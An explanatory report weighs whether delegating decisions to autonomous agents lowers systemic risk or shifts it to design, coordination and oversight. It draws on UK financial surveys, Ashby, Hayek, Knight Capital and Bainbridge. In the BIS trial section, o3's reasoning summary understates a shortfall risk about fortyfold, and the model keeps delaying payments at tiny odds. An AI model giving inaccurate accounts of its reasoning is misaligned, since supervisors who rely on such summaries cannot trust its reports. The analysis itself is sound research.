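# Does delegating decisions to autonomous agents reduce systemic risk or move it elsewhere?

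## What is delegated and what systemic risk means

An autonomous agent is software that chooses and carries out actions toward a goal without a person approving each one. Such agents place orders in financial markets, shift work between servers in cloud data centres and steer some vehicles. Markets, power grids, cloud services and transport networks have many interdependent parts and sometimes fail in ways their operators did not foresee. Some people conclude that agents should make more of the decisions in these systems, because they can watch more signals than a person and react sooner. Critics reply that the danger then moves into the agents' design, coordination and supervision, or that agents bring dangers of their own. The two sides can easily misunderstand each other, because individual operators can make fewer errors without the whole system failing less often, and vice versa.

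### Advice, limited action and broad autonomy

Delegation means giving an agent the authority to decide and act, not only to advise. A bank that screens payments for fraud, for example, might use software in any of three ways. If the software only advises, it marks a payment as suspicious and a clerk decides whether to block it, so she has delegated nothing, however much she relies on the software. If it may act within set limits, it blocks payments itself up to, say, £10,000 and passes larger ones to the clerk. With broad autonomy, it picks the accounts to examine, freezes some of them and moves on to the next, and staff review its actions afterwards.

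Regulators use narrower definitions. *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), from the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors the UK financial system as a whole, describes agentic AI as systems that act autonomously toward specified goals, use tools, learn from feedback and adapt to changing surroundings. According to TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026), the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, describes systems that plan, reason and execute tasks with limited human oversight. A simple trading algorithm that sells when a price crosses a line probably meets neither definition, but it sells without human approval. This report counts it as an agent because whether somebody can stop an action before it takes effect matters much more to the system than how sophisticated the software is.

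According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Financial Policy Committee, spoke in November 2026 of a "new age of delegation", but also stressed that people have long delegated to others and risked the delegate having different aims. Software differs from a human delegate in at least one way that bears on systemic risk. When one broker misunderstands an instruction, other brokers don't necessarily make the same mistake, but a misunderstanding built into a widely used model is present in every copy.

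*The Mills Review*, a 2026 review from the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, says the turning point comes when AI moves from recommending to acting. As firms and consumers delegate more, it says, the risk shifts from harm within one firm towards harm across the system. That seems right as a tendency, but AI that only gives advice can also create systemic risk. The Financial Policy Committee warns that if many lenders consult models with the same weakness, they may all misjudge the same risks and misprice credit together. This can happen even when a person approves every loan.

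### Systemic risk and Perrow's two dimensions

Systemic risk is the chance that failures spread or coincide so widely that the whole system stops working. A bank that cannot pay its debts may leave a second bank unable to pay a third. Banks can also fail at the same time without affecting one another, for example if they all install the same faulty software update on the same morning. Limiting the banks' exposure to one another would help only in the first case.

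The Financial Policy Committee describes a stable system as one that keeps supplying vital services in a way that "absorbs rather than amplifies shocks". It adds that instability can arise from firms' collective behaviour even when supervisors have the risks inside each firm well under control. This also applies to agents. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Committee's November 2026 assessment includes the possibility that agents drain liquidity from markets or banks while each one pursues exactly the objective its owner intended. Testing agents one at a time would not reveal this risk.

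In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow gave the standard account of why some systems are prone to such failures. He sorted systems along two dimensions. The first, interactive complexity, is high when parts affect one another in ways that operators did not plan and cannot easily see. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve stuck open, but a lamp in the control room showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. Operators believed the valve was shut, misread the water level in the cooling system and cut back the emergency cooling that the reactor needed.

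Tight coupling, the second dimension, means there is little slack or time between one event and the next, so a fault spreads before anyone can act. When a heavily loaded line in a power grid disconnects, its current immediately moves to neighbouring lines, which also disconnect if they overload.

Perrow worried about systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Operators of a complex system need time to work out what is happening, and tight coupling leaves them little. He concluded that such systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them, though researchers who study unusually reliable organisations dispute this. Delegation can change both complexity and coupling, and not necessarily for the better on each. An agent may act in the short time a tightly coupled system allows, when a person could not. But it also adds a part whose interactions with the others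 somebody has to understand, and many agents acting quickly may use up slack that the system used to have.

### What would count as reducing, relocating or adding risk

To judge a particular case of delegation one has to compare five quantities before and after it:

1. how often individual parts fail
2. how far their failures coincide
3. how large the resulting loss is
4. how much time remains to intervene
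5. who bears the loss

The first is the easiest to measure and the most likely to appear in a business case for automation. The others are easier to overlook, and finance already has an example of each.

Failures can coincide even when no operator has made a mistake. Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, described one such event in a speech covered in The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*. In June 2026 a US export-control directive on two advanced AI models led their provider to suspend access, and European users abruptly lost both. Access to one model returned weeks later, while the other remained restricted to organisations that the US administration had vetted. Every bank whose agents relied on those models would have lost those agents on the same day, even if its own record was perfect.

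Losses need not grow in proportion to the number of failures. Customers can go to another bank when one payment system is down, but not when all of them are. Faster movement of money can also be dangerous, even if nobody makes more mistakes. According to the Business Quarter account, widespread use of agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments, leaving institutions and regulators less time to respond to a liquidity shortage.

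Who bears the loss depends partly on the law, which is not settled. Business Quarter reports that the Committee pointed to open questions about accountability, liability and compensation when an automated transaction goes wrong, and that firms will have to establish which system started a transaction, for whom, and with what authority. Legal 500 describes a joint statement in which four UK regulators hold that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation that deploys it. This narrows the question of accountability, but it does not help a customer who cannot show which organisation's agent acted.

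Delegation reduces systemic risk if the probability of a system-wide failure, weighted by the damage it would do, goes down and no matching risk appears elsewhere. It relocates risk if reducing it in one part of the system increases it in another. For example, a bank that lets agents handle payments may make fewer payment errors but come to depend on a model provider whose outage would stop all payments. Delegation adds risk if the increase is larger than the reduction, or if the agents can fail in new ways. Relocating a risk can be sensible if the party taking it on can see it, control it and absorb the losses. It becomes a problem when the party that gains from delegation reports the improvement while the risk has moved to someone who never agreed to bear it.

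### One hundred operators and one hundred copies

The first two quantities can differ greatly, as a small calculation shows. Suppose that 100 human operators each fail on 1% of days, independently of one another, so that an average of one fails per day. If 100 copies of a single agent replace them, each copy might fail on only 0.2% of days, but because the copies are identical and receive the same inputs, they all fail together. The average drops to 0.2 failures a day, an 80% improvement.

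The number of human operators who fail in a day follows the binomial distribution, so the chance that exactly *k* fail is C(100, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(100−*k*), where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* operators from 100. On any given day, either all the copies fail or none do.

| | 100 independent operators | 100 identical copies |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 1 | 0.2 |
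| Days with no failure | 36.6% | 99.8% |
| Days with 5 or more failures | 0.34% | 0.2% |
| Days with 6 or more failures | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| Days with 10 or more failures | about 1 in 13 million | 1 in 500 |
| Days with 50 or more failures | about 6 in 10^72 | 1 in 500 |

At least half the copies would fail on the same day about once every 500 days, or 16 months, whereas it is practically impossible for at least half the human operators to do so. Between those days, the copies would look very reliable. A manager who watched them for a year would have a roughly even chance of seeing no failures, while with human operators there would be at least one failure on most days.

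Whether the swap makes the system safer depends on how many failed parts it can tolerate. The copies are safer if the system stops when five parts fail, but the human operators are safer if it takes six. The size of the loss also matters. If each failure causes a loss of one unit and losses add up, switching to the copies cuts the expected loss from 1 to 0.2 units a day. But if a total outage causes an extra loss *L* on top of its hundred separate failures, the expected loss with the copies is 0.002 × (100 + *L*). This exceeds the human operators' 1 unit when *L* is greater than 400, meaning that the total outage is more than five times as bad as a hundred separate failures. That is quite likely for a country's payment system but implausible for a village's parking meters.

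The example deliberately exaggerates the difference between people and agents. It assumes that people fail independently, although real people go through the same training, read the same news and sometimes panic together. If the 100 operators also had a common failure once in 500 days, the copies would do better on every line of the table. The example also assumes that agents always fail together, although their owners may use different models, data and instructions. The results for cases between these extremes depend on how strongly agents' errors correlate in practice, which has to be measured. Still, the example shows that a lower average failure rate alone is not evidence of lower systemic risk.

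### How far delegation has gone in finance

Finance has unusually good figures on how much authority firms have handed over. The Bank of England and the FCA survey UK financial firms about AI every two years and published the fourth edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. There were 196 respondents, of whom 105 completed the full questionnaire with its detailed questions on agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the results for those 105 by level of autonomy:

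| What the agents may do | Share of full-survey respondents |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% |
| Execute actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Initiate and execute actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

Most coverage led with the 80% of firms that have deployed agents. Under the definition above, decision support is advice rather than delegation. The percentages add up to 150, so many firms must have reported more than one level. The share that has delegated any action is therefore between 46% and 70%, depending on how much the lower three rows overlap. Two of the 105 firms (2%) reported broad autonomy.

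Firms also limit which tasks they delegate. Productivity tools and coding agents are the most common, DIGIT reports, and 16% of respondents use agents for automated communication with customers. No more than 9% let agents execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers, or planned to in the following year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not allow AI to decide trades on its own, according to a Financial Times report relayed in 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). These limits do not mean that people approve every order, because conventional algorithms have placed orders without case-by-case approval for decades. Firms may well not have thought of those algorithms when answering questions about AI agents.

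Other surveys seem to contradict each other because they count different things. TechCentral cites a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey in which 52% of financial respondents reported active adoption of agentic AI, but 29 of those 52 percentage points were pilots. Lagarde said in a speech reported by The Brussels Times that 5% of asset managers give AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades, a figure that doesn't separate advice from action.

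The UK survey describes only the firms that took part, not the whole sector, as Legal 500 notes. Its percentages are also a poor measure of systemic importance, because they count a small broker the same as a large bank. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that the ten respondents with the most AI accounted for 62% of all the systems that firms rated as highly material to their business. We therefore cannot tell from the percentage whether two broadly autonomous firms are negligible or matter a good deal.

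The same survey's figures on shared dependence are much less reassuring than those on autonomy. DIGIT reports that outside suppliers provided 53% of the highly material systems, up from 35% two years earlier. According to Lewis Silkin, the three largest cloud and computing providers made up 79% of the relationships that firms reported, and the three largest suppliers of access to AI models made up 54%. Lewis Silkin also reports that only a minority of firms had tested a plan for leaving their cloud provider. 凤凰网 reports that only 24% said they understood their third-party systems in depth, while 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances. A shared supplier gives two firms' agents a common way to fail, even where the agents differ or only advise.

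Business Quarter reports that in November 2026 the Financial Policy Committee considered the use of agentic AI in systemically important financial functions still limited, and wanted safeguards to develop in step with the authority that firms give to agents. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), which sets out the Committee's assessment, says that recent incidents show how hard it is to control agents, both singly and in groups. It links growing AI capabilities to greater cyber and operational risk and to deeper interconnection through shared technologies and providers. Agents can therefore threaten financial stability before many firms let them trade. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, had said in June that trading firms were using autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk operational tasks, but that this could change quickly, according to CNA's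 *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*.

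## The case that agents lower systemic risk

The usual argument for delegation starts from how unpredictable complex systems are. A data centre's emergency manual may cover a failed disk and a surge in traffic, but not a disk that fails during a surge while engineers are halfway through a software update. With 30 possible faults, each either present or absent, there are more than a billion combinations, and nobody can write a billion instructions. The argument then runs as follows:

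1. Nobody can forecast a complex system well enough to write every response in advance.
2. Its safety therefore depends on how quickly its parts adapt to local conditions.
3. People lack the speed, attention and information to adapt well enough.
4. Agents have more of all three.
5. Delegating decisions to agents therefore makes a system-wide failure less likely.

In *On agent-based software engineering* (2000), the computer scientist Nicholas Jennings argued that the unpredictability of large software systems is a reason to build them from agents. He thought it futile to work through every possibility at the design stage, because the parts of such a system interact at times and for reasons that its designers can't foresee. Designers should instead let each part decide, while the system is running, when to act and when to ask another part for help. Jennings expected this to make complex software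 easier to build, a more modest claim than saying it makes a banking system less likely to collapse. He also acknowledged that no quantitative data showed agents to be better than other methods.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The idea that a regulator needs enough responses to match its disturbances comes from the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He described regulation as a game played on a table of outcomes. Each row is a disturbance, each column is a response the regulator can make, and each cell is the outcome. The disturbance comes first, then the regulator sees it and picks a column.

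Ashby's law of requisite variety applies when each disturbance would lead to a different outcome if the regulator always made the same response. Suppose there are 16 disturbances and 4 responses. Each response can produce a given outcome for at most one disturbance, so the 4 responses can produce it for at most 4 disturbances. The regulator therefore has to accept at least 16/4 = 4 different outcomes. With 16 responses the minimum is 16/16 = 1, so the regulator can hold a single outcome whatever happens, provided that every disturbance has a response that produces it. Ashby usually wrote the law with logarithms, as *V*<sub>O</sub> ≥ *V*<sub>D</sub> − *V*<sub>R</sub>, where the three terms are the variety of outcomes, disturbances and responses.

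Suppose a bank's payment account can be short by any whole number of millions from £0m to £15m, and the cash manager can top it up by £0m, £4m, £8m or £12m. She can always reduce the shortfall to £0m, £1m, £2m or £3m, which leaves four possible outcomes. With top-ups of £0m, £1m, £2m and £3m, she could also reduce the possible outcomes to four, but they would be shortfalls of £0m, £4m, £8m and £12m. The law sets a minimum number of outcomes but doesn't limit how bad they are, so a regulator needs the right responses as well as enough of them.

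Ashby also linked regulation to communication, which supports the claim that people lack attention and information. A regulator can't counter more variety than it can take in and pass on. In one of his exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. Ten signallers report to him, each sending 60 letters a minute for eight hours at two bits a letter. That comes to 576,000 bits a day, less than 6% of what he would need. Even with perfect intelligence, he could dictate only 360,000 bits of orders in a 12-hour day. Someone watching thousands of servers has much the same problem, and software that reads every server's signals can take in more information.

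Speed matters in Ashby's account too. The game assumes that the regulator finishes its response before the outcome begins to form, as when a mouse reaches its hole before the cat strikes. If the regulator is too slow, one remedy is to move information faster. In Ashby's example, merchants cable ahead so that a port can prepare for a ship with perishable cargo.

But some regulators, such as thermostats, detect a disturbance only through its effect on the outcome. Ashby showed that these can't be perfect, because the steadier they hold the outcome, the less information they receive. They have to let small errors through to prevent large ones. A faster agent has the same limit unless it can detect disturbances before they affect the outcome.

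Ashby's law is not evidence that agents work. Ashby stressed that it doesn't depend on experiment and follows from how outcomes can fit into a table. A regulator needs enough responses to regulate well, but having enough doesn't guarantee that it will.

### Hayek on local knowledge

Ashby applied the law to dictators, writing that Hitler's power to regulate Germany amounted to that of one man, however total his control seemed. The economist Friedrich Hayek had already made a related case against central planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argued that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among people who each know something about their own time and place. For example, a shipper knows which steamer will sail half empty, and a manager knows which machine is idle. Much of this knowledge never reaches a planner, because statisticians have to lump together things that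 differ in location or quality. Hayek saw the economic problem as mainly one of adapting rapidly to change, and wanted to leave decisions to the "man on the spot".

Supporters of delegation can argue that an agent can read one bank's payment queue or the temperature of one transformer and act without waiting for a control room to collect data from everywhere else. This fits Hayek's case for local decisions well, but it doesn't show that software should make them. Hayek's "man on the spot" was a person who knew much that was never written down. A loan officer may know that a firm is paying late because its warehouse flooded, while an agent may have only the list of late payments. And if hundreds of banks run copies of one model, they will apply the same judgement to their local data, whereas Hayek envisaged many people deciding separately.

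Hayek also warned that decentralisation "answers only part of our problem". People on the spot need a way to fit their decisions to everyone else's, and in markets they have prices. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users everywhere economise without knowing whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal. Agents need a comparable signal, which many systems lack. A bank that delays a payment may leave another short of cash, but no price shows the first bank how much trouble the delay has caused.

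### Self-managing computers

In 2001 IBM declared that a looming crisis of software complexity was the main obstacle to progress in its industry. Paul Horn, its senior vice president of research, introduced the idea of autonomic computing in a speech that March, naming it after the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heart rate and body temperature without conscious effort. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, by the IBM researchers Kephart and Chess (2003), described computers that would manage themselves according to goals set by administrators. It predicted that computer systems would soon be too large for even the most skilled people to install, tune and maintain, or to respond in time to rapidly changing demands, and called self-management "the only option remaining".

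In Kephart and Chess's design, each component, such as a server or a database, has managing software that monitors it, analyses the findings, plans changes and carries them out. They gave the example of an accounting system that installs an upgrade with five new modules. Within minutes, automatic tests find faulty output in three of them, and the system returns to the old version. Another program then combines the log files with a map of which modules depend on which, identifies which of the three caused the fault and sends a report to a developer. They also expected self-managing systems to defend themselves as a whole against cascading failures that local repairs had not stopped.

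Kephart and Chess wanted the handover to be gradual. Software would at first only collect information, then suggest actions, and then make lower-level decisions once people trusted it. Administrators would make fewer, more general decisions.

All this was a research goal rather than a result. White, Hanson and other IBM researchers, including Kephart and Chess, reported in a follow-up, *An Architectural Approach to Autonomic Computing*, that they had validated many of the ideas in two prototype systems. Prototypes can show that a mechanism works, but they can hardly show that it prevents rare failures across a large network.

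Kephart and Chess expected self-management to lead to far fewer human errors, but also to magnify any mistake people made in setting the goals. They warned that an attacker who changed those goals would gain more leverage than in an ordinary system. Engineers would find it virtually impossible to build test systems as large and complex as the real ones. And where each agent learns from an environment made up mostly of other learning agents, there is no guarantee that their behavior will stabilize.

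Ashby pointed out that a perfect regulator gives whoever sets its target complete control of the outcome. The regulator will therefore achieve a mistaken target as reliably as a sensible one, which helps explain the worry about goals.

### Adapting badly, and disturbing one another

Even if people are as slow and inattentive as the argument claims, its conclusion doesn't follow. Fixed plans fail when events are unpredictable, but that doesn't mean a given agent adapts well. An agent that responds within a millisecond can still choose the wrong response and make matters worse.

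Ashby and Roger Conant later wrote an article titled "Every Good Regulator of a System Must be a Model of that System", which Crutchfield's *Requisite Complexity* revisits in light of more recent complexity research. If the title is right, an agent needs a good model of a system that nobody can forecast. A defender of delegation can answer that the agent only needs to foresee how the system will respond over the next few seconds. That may well be enough to balance the load between two servers, but it is less reassuring about failures that spread. Jennings noted that interactions within a subsystem are typically at least ten times as frequent as interactions between subsystems, and more predictable. An agent that learns from local experience will therefore have the least data on the links between subsystems, along which a failure would spread.

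Another problem is that the agents belong to the system they regulate, so one agent's actions can add to the variation another must offset. Suppose a second bank's agent may withhold £0m, £16m, £32m or £48m that it owes to the bank whose account can be short by £0m to £15m. The first bank's shortfall can now take 16 × 4 = 64 values. If the first bank has an agent with 16 possible top-ups, at least 64/16 = 4 outcomes remain, the same minimum as when its cash manager had only four top-ups and faced no other agent.

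Giving both agents more options need not help, because an extra response for one agent can also be an extra disturbance for the other. Suppose each agent has *n* possible actions, and each combination of one of the 16 outside disturbances and the other agent's action has its own effect. Each agent then faces 16 × *n* disturbances with only *n* responses, so at least 16 outcomes remain however large *n* is.

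This result depends on the agents acting independently of the outside disturbance. If the second agent always responds to a given disturbance in the same way, there are still only 16 combinations, and 16 responses may be enough. So agents that respond to events in a fixed way can be easier to cope with than more inventive ones. But experiments on herding suggest that fixed responses are dangerous when many agents share them.

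### Agents that absorb disturbances

Defenders' best reply is that designers can build agents and their surroundings to absorb disturbances instead of passing them on. Ashby allowed for this. If each outcome of a given response results from *k* different disturbances, the minimum number of outcomes falls from disturbances/responses to disturbances/(*k* × responses), which leaves the regulator less to do. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a page from the Principia Cybernetica project, calls this reduction buffering.

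The bank can get this effect by keeping a reserve. If it sets aside £3m, it can pay everyone on time as long as the remaining shortfall is no more than £3m. Shortfalls of £0m, £1m, £2m and £3m then count as one outcome, so *k* is 4. By choosing from 16 top-up sizes, from £0m to £60m in steps of £4m, the agent can bring any of the 64 possible shortfalls within the reserve.

| Disturbances | Responses | Times each outcome appears in a column (*k*) | Fewest possible outcomes |
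|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 16 | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| 64 | 16 | 1 | 4 |
| 64 | 16 | 4 | 1 |

The reply is sound, but it requires a substantial buffer, and somebody has to pay for it, whether it is cash, spare servers or unused capacity on a power line. The buffer has to be large enough to cover what the other agents may do as well as outside shocks. If a third bank's agent can also withhold any of four amounts, each with its own effect on the total, there are 256 possible shortfalls. With 16 top-ups, *k* then has to be 16, which means a reserve of £15m instead of £3m. Designers may be able to avoid this by restricting what each agent can do to its neighbours, but they would then give up some of the freedom to adapt that was the reason for using agents.

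The agent also has to end the disturbance rather than pass it on. A bank that covers its shortfall by withholding money from a third bank has only moved the risk, even though its own record looks better.

The argument from unpredictability is therefore most convincing where disturbances are frequent and local, people are too slow to counter them, and the agent's responses stay within a buffer that others don't depend on. Restarting a crashed server can fit that description if there are enough spare servers. The argument is harder to make for tightly coupled systems, because they lack slack and a faster agent doesn't add any. If owners hold smaller reserves because they have fast agents, the reduced capacity to absorb shocks may cancel out the benefit of reacting faster.

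### A trial in bank payments

In *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, Aldasoro and Desai (2025) tested whether a general-purpose language model could manage a bank's cash during the day. Large banks pay one another through systems that settle each payment individually and at once. A bank can fund its payments with money from the central bank, for which it has to put up collateral, or wait to use money coming in from other banks. Holding more cash is expensive, but waiting delays the bank's own payments.

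Aldasoro and Desai described scenarios to o3, an OpenAI model that works through intermediate steps before it answers, and asked what it would do as the bank's cash manager. They gave it no special training. In the simplest scenario, the bank has $10, two $1 payments are waiting, and an urgent $10 payment may arrive in the next period. In a more complicated one, payments of $1 and $2 are waiting, there is a 90% chance that $2 will come in, and there is a 50% chance of an urgent $10 payment later. The last scenario runs over three periods and asks how much cash to set aside at the start. They ran each ten times:

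| Scenario | Usual answer | Runs with that answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two $1 payments waiting | Delay both | 10 of 10 |
| $1 and $2 payments waiting | Send $1, hold $2 | 9 of 10 |
| Cash for three periods | Set aside $5 | 8 of 10 |

The model was very consistent in the simplest case, giving the same answer when Aldasoro and Desai changed the wording or scaled the amounts up to $1 billion. It also kept delaying both payments as the chance of the urgent payment fell from 50% to 0.5%, and still did so in 7 of 10 runs at 0.1%. Aldasoro and Desai present this as a sign of prudence. But at odds of one in a thousand, delaying is worthwhile only if missing the urgent payment would cost more than a thousand times as much as the delay. The prompt gave no costs, so the model's consistency doesn't show that its judgement was good.

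In another scenario, the model sent $1 and held $2, a decision Aldasoro and Desai call "not fully optimal". Sending $1 leaves the bank with $9, and sending $2 leaves it with $8. In both cases it can make the urgent $10 payment only if the expected $2 arrives, so sending the smaller payment cleared less of the queue without reducing the risk.

In the three-period scenario, the bank has to send $5 in the first period and has a 90% chance of an urgent $10 payment in the second. It has a 99% chance of receiving $5 in each of those periods. If it starts with $5, it needs both receipts to cover the urgent payment. If the receipts are independent, the chance that it has to borrow is 0.9 × (1 − 0.99²), or about 1.8%. The model's summary of its reasoning gave this chance as 0.045%, about 40 times too low. Its choice not to set aside another $5 is still reasonable, because doing so would cost 7.5 cents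 for certain, which is worth paying only if a shortage would cost more than about $4. But a supervisor who relied on the summary would have badly underestimated how often the bank would run short.

Aldasoro and Desai then had an agent version of ChatGPT open an online form and answer multiple-choice questions. Some questions described suspicious instructions, such as several $50 million transfers from a client who usually sends between $1 million and $5 million. The agent completed the form without help and tended to ask for a person when it met possible fraud or an operational problem. It moved no money, so the experiment did not test how it would handle delegated payments.

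The results support a limited version of the claim that agents have the necessary abilities. An untrained model can make sensible choices in small, clearly described cases, and Aldasoro and Desai got consistent results when they repeated key scenarios with the newer GPT-5. But they did not compare the model with human cash managers or with the rule-based software that already handles many routine payments. They also did not test it on anything unpredictable. Most prompts stated the odds of each event, whereas the argument for delegation assumes that nobody knows those odds. Aldasoro and Desai warn that agents may do badly in crises outside their training data.

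The largest gap is that Aldasoro and Desai tested agents one at a time, each considering only its own bank's costs, so the experiments don't show how a system of agents would behave. The $2 that one bank expects with 90% probability has to come from another bank. If that other bank's agent holds back small payments as readily as o3 did, the money may not arrive, and the first bank then has a reason to hold back more. Aldasoro and Desai note that delays can escalate into gridlock in extreme cases, and that similar systems at many banks might act in step. In a policy brief on the same experiments, they recommend simulating many agents together before any system-wide use, and starting with low-risk work such as non-urgent payments, with people still in the loop.

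## The case that the risk moves to design, coordination and oversight

Some critics think that delegation mostly moves risk from everyday decisions, where mistakes are frequent and small, to design, coordination and oversight, where they are rare and large. In their view, an agent can make fewer mistakes than the clerk it replaces while the system still fails about as badly. Somebody still has to decide what the agent should do, fit its actions to everyone else's and step in when it goes wrong. The economists who tested a language model as a bank's cash manager advised keeping people in the loop, but these critics would ask what those people will be able to do.

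These critics can accept that agents are faster and more attentive than people, and their argument relies on it. Firms delegate because nobody has time to consider each case, which also means nobody has time to notice the agent's mistakes.

### Design and the Knight Capital loss

Suppose a bank employs 200 clerks to check payments for fraud. If one of them misreads the guidance on charities, a colleague may well notice that he treats similar payments differently. If the bank replaces the clerks with an agent and its designer misreads the guidance, the agent repeats the mistake across the whole bank, and no clerk is left handling similar payments differently to reveal it. The bank now relies on a few people to judge in advance what 200 clerks used to judge case by case.

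Engineers often automate because they consider operators unreliable. But designers' errors can also be a major source of operating problems, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She added that people who had collected data on these errors were reluctant to publish it because the figures were hard to interpret. Individual accidents are easier to interpret, and one of the best documented happened at the US broker Knight Capital.

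On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital's order-routing software, SMARS, sent out unwanted orders for about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million. Its trading made up about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US securities regulator, the SEC, whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied. SMARS took in a customer's order, known as a parent order, and sent smaller child orders to exchanges and other trading venues to fill it. Nobody approved the child orders one by one, so SMARS was an autonomous agent, though a simple one.

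The fault dated from 2003, when Knight stopped using a SMARS function named Power Peg but left its code on the servers. A counter added up the shares already traded and stopped Power Peg's child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked. In 2012 it wrote new code so that customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors, and reused the on-off flag that had once activated Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time. It installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the installation.

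On 1 August, seven servers handled the programme's orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg. Power Peg no longer had a working counter, so it kept sending child orders no matter how many shares Knight had already traded. SMARS turned 212 parent orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, at roughly 1,500 trades per second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

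A clerk who has bought the 500 shares a customer wanted knows to stop, but software stops only if somebody has written that instruction and kept it working through every later change. While looking for the cause of the fault, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which started Power Peg on those as well.

In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half the volume and the price moved by more than 10%, so some other investors got worse prices and some got better. But Power Peg was Knight's own code, so the error repeated within the firm without spreading to other brokers' routers. The danger is greater when many operators share a design, as airlines did with Boeing's 737 MAX, whose flight-control software could act on a single faulty sensor.

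### Coordination when every part does its job

A cloud data centre might use three agents. One switches off idle servers to save electricity, another moves work away from servers that overheat, and a third postpones backups until demand is low. On a hot, busy afternoon, the servers that should take over the displaced work could be off, and the latest backup could be two days old. Each agent would have done its task, and its owner could prove it from the logs, but nobody would have been responsible for keeping enough spare capacity. When people did these jobs, a shift manager might have heard about all of these decisions informally.

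According to *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), people who delegate to other people convey the wider purpose of a task through conversation and shared habits, but someone has to spell it out for an agent beforehand. Part of the coordination problem therefore returns to the designers.

Knight had a small version of this problem when one part of its order system recorded that the parent orders were complete, but the information never reached SMARS. Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents, told the trade magazine Control that accidents increasingly happen "even though nothing failed", because of the system's design and the way its components interact.

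But people also coordinate badly. *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (Perrow, 1981) describes a memo that might have prevented the accident. In September 1977, operators at a similar plant in Ohio cut back the emergency cooling after a relief valve stuck open, just as operators at Three Mile Island would 18 months later. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built both reactors, wrote a memo proposing a warning to every plant with the same equipment. It reached a manager in customer services, who said he had passed it to two subordinates, but neither remembered seeing it. When a colleague finally asked him about it at the water cooler, he said there was no problem, and the colleague couldn't tell which of two problems he meant. The company sent out the warning only after the accident. Perrow concluded that everyone at the company had done what they were supposed to do.

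Agents could have passed that warning to every plant within seconds. Perrow doubted that faster communication would help, because US utilities already sent their regulator about 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year, which it had no good way to analyse. Software can now sort 2,000 reports far more easily than a regulator could in 1981, so delegation might improve this kind of coordination. It may worsen coordination where agents react to one another's actions, as trading algorithms did in the US flash crash of May 2010.

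### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Faulty designs and clashes between agents matter less if a person catches them in time. Bainbridge explained why automation makes that person's job harder. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

Her argument begins with designers who want to remove the operator. They automate every task they know how to automate, which leaves the operator with an arbitrary mix of tasks and perhaps little support for doing them. The operator also has to watch the automatic system and, if it fails, either call for help or take over.

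An expert operator who only watches an automated plant loses practice and may become inexperienced again. Experienced operators bring a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while inexperienced ones overshoot and swing back and forth around the target. If the expert takes over and the readings swing, she can't easily tell whether the plant or her own adjustments are at fault. Her knowledge also fades, because people best recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations wouldn't have.

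An operator taking control also needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it. Someone who has to take over at once must act on very little information.

Monitoring an automatic system is no easier. Vigilance studies had found that even highly motivated people can't effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. An automatic alarm can do the monitoring instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. The operator also can't check each decision as the computer makes it, because the computer is faster and weighs more factors than she can. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The automatic system can also hide a fault by compensating for it, until the fault is too large to control.

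When the operator has to take over, something is probably wrong with the process, so she needs to be more skilled and less busy than usual. But she is out of practice, and she also has to correct her own clumsy adjustments. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems may require the most spending on operator training, because their operators so rarely have to intervene.

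Knight's staff had a similar problem. From 8:01 that morning, almost 90 minutes before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building in an account with a $2 million limit, but the monitoring tool didn't display the limit, raised no alarm and fell behind when trading was heavy. Staff couldn't quickly find the source of the position, and SMARS kept trading while they searched.

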